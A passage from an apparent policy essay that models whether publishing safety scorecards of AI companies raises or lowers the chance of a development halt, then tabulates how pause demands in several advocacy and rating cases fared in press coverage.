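| Scoring makes a halt much less likely | 5% | 43.3% |
| Failing grades make a halt more likely | 25% | 34.1% |

If scoring lowers the chance of a halt from 20% to just under 13%, that loss cancels out the gain from safer companies. If failing grades instead help persuade governments to order a halt, and the chance rises to 25%, scoring helps both by making companies safer and by making a halt more likely.

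An abolitionist has more to lose from scoring if a halt was likely to begin with. If the chance of a halt was 50%, a drop of 4.5 points would cancel the gain from scoring. If it was below about 8%, scoring would reduce the overall risk even if it eliminated any chance of a halt. So two people can agree about all the effects of scorecards and still disagree about publishing them, because they disagree about how likely a halt is.

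The size of the improvement matters just as much. If scoring cut each company's risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, a drop of less than one percentage point in the chance of a halt would cancel the gain. This should worry defenders of the AI Safety Index, since the changes that have followed its advice so far are mostly disclosures. Publishing a whistleblowing policy may well reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but probably not by as much as a tenth.

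The example makes several assumptions that may be false.

- *The three risks are independent.* If the same circumstances would cause a catastrophe at all three companies, the risks overlap. With complete overlap the total is just C's risk, which scoring cuts from 30% to 27%. It would then take a drop of about 9 points in the chance of a halt to cancel the gain.
- *A halt removes all the risk.* A halt might come too late, or leave out a fourth company. If it removed only half the risk, scoring could lower the chance of a halt by about 16 points before the gain was gone.
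- *Scoring doesn't affect the pace of development.* If first place helped A to hire better researchers and build faster, and B and C sped up to match, all three risks might rise.
- *Scoring makes all three companies safer by the same proportion.* Wan and colleagues' results on transparency suggest instead that the worst companies respond most. In this example that would be good news, because C has the most risk to cut.

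The answer depends on how much scoring reduces risk and how much it changes the chance of a halt, and nobody has measured either. Gary Francione's argument about uneasy customers is a reason to expect scoring to make a halt less likely, while Max Tegmark's use of poor grades to argue for regulation is a reason to expect the opposite. The calculation also won't persuade someone who thinks it wrong to advise a wrongdoer at all. But nearly everyone would tell Smith to be gentle if they were sure they couldn't stop him.

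### The AI cases compared

In the cases covered here, the press most reliably reported a verdict on whether companies should continue frontier development when it was part of the judgment or demand itself. Guido Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop, so a reporter who described his demand had to include that. PauseAI put its call for a moratorium on a different page from its letter to Google DeepMind, and the press left it out. Bad grades were also reliably reported, but reporting that a company failed doesn't tell readers that it should stop.

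| Case | Standard used | Verdict on continuing attached? | Did the verdict survive in public use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's review for MIRI, 2023 | Absolute (tolerable risk to civilization), followed by a ranking | Yes, he wanted an indefinite pause | Poorly: one summary omitted it and another weakened it |
| Leverhulme Centre reviewers, 2023 | Absolute (the UK government's recommended practices) | No | There was none to lose |
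| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | Absolute in 2023, partly relative to competitors from 2026 | Yes, scaling could continue if the company met its safety conditions | The word "responsible" survived, but the commitment to pause did not |
| AI Lab Watch | Absolute (one researcher's list of necessary actions) | No | There was none to lose |
| SaferAI | Absolute (risk management in older industries) | No, only that low scores probably mean inadequate risk management | "Very weak" and "inadequate" reached the headlines |
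| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Absolute (disclosure only) | No | There was none to lose |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Absolute for the grades, relative in the order of companies | In part: the panel wanted companies to honor their promises to pause | In part: headlines stressed failure or broken pledges, but several stories opened with the winner |
| PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google's own promises | Yes on the protest page, no in the letter | No, press reports didn't explain that PauseAI wants a pause |
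| Reichstadter's hunger strike, 2025 | Absolute (no frontier development) | Yes, it was the whole demand | Yes, the press quoted his call to stop |
| Carlsmith on joining Anthropic, 2025 | Relative (Anthropic against its competitors) | Yes, he thought a wiser world would let no company build superintelligence yet | Unknown beyond the readers of his post |
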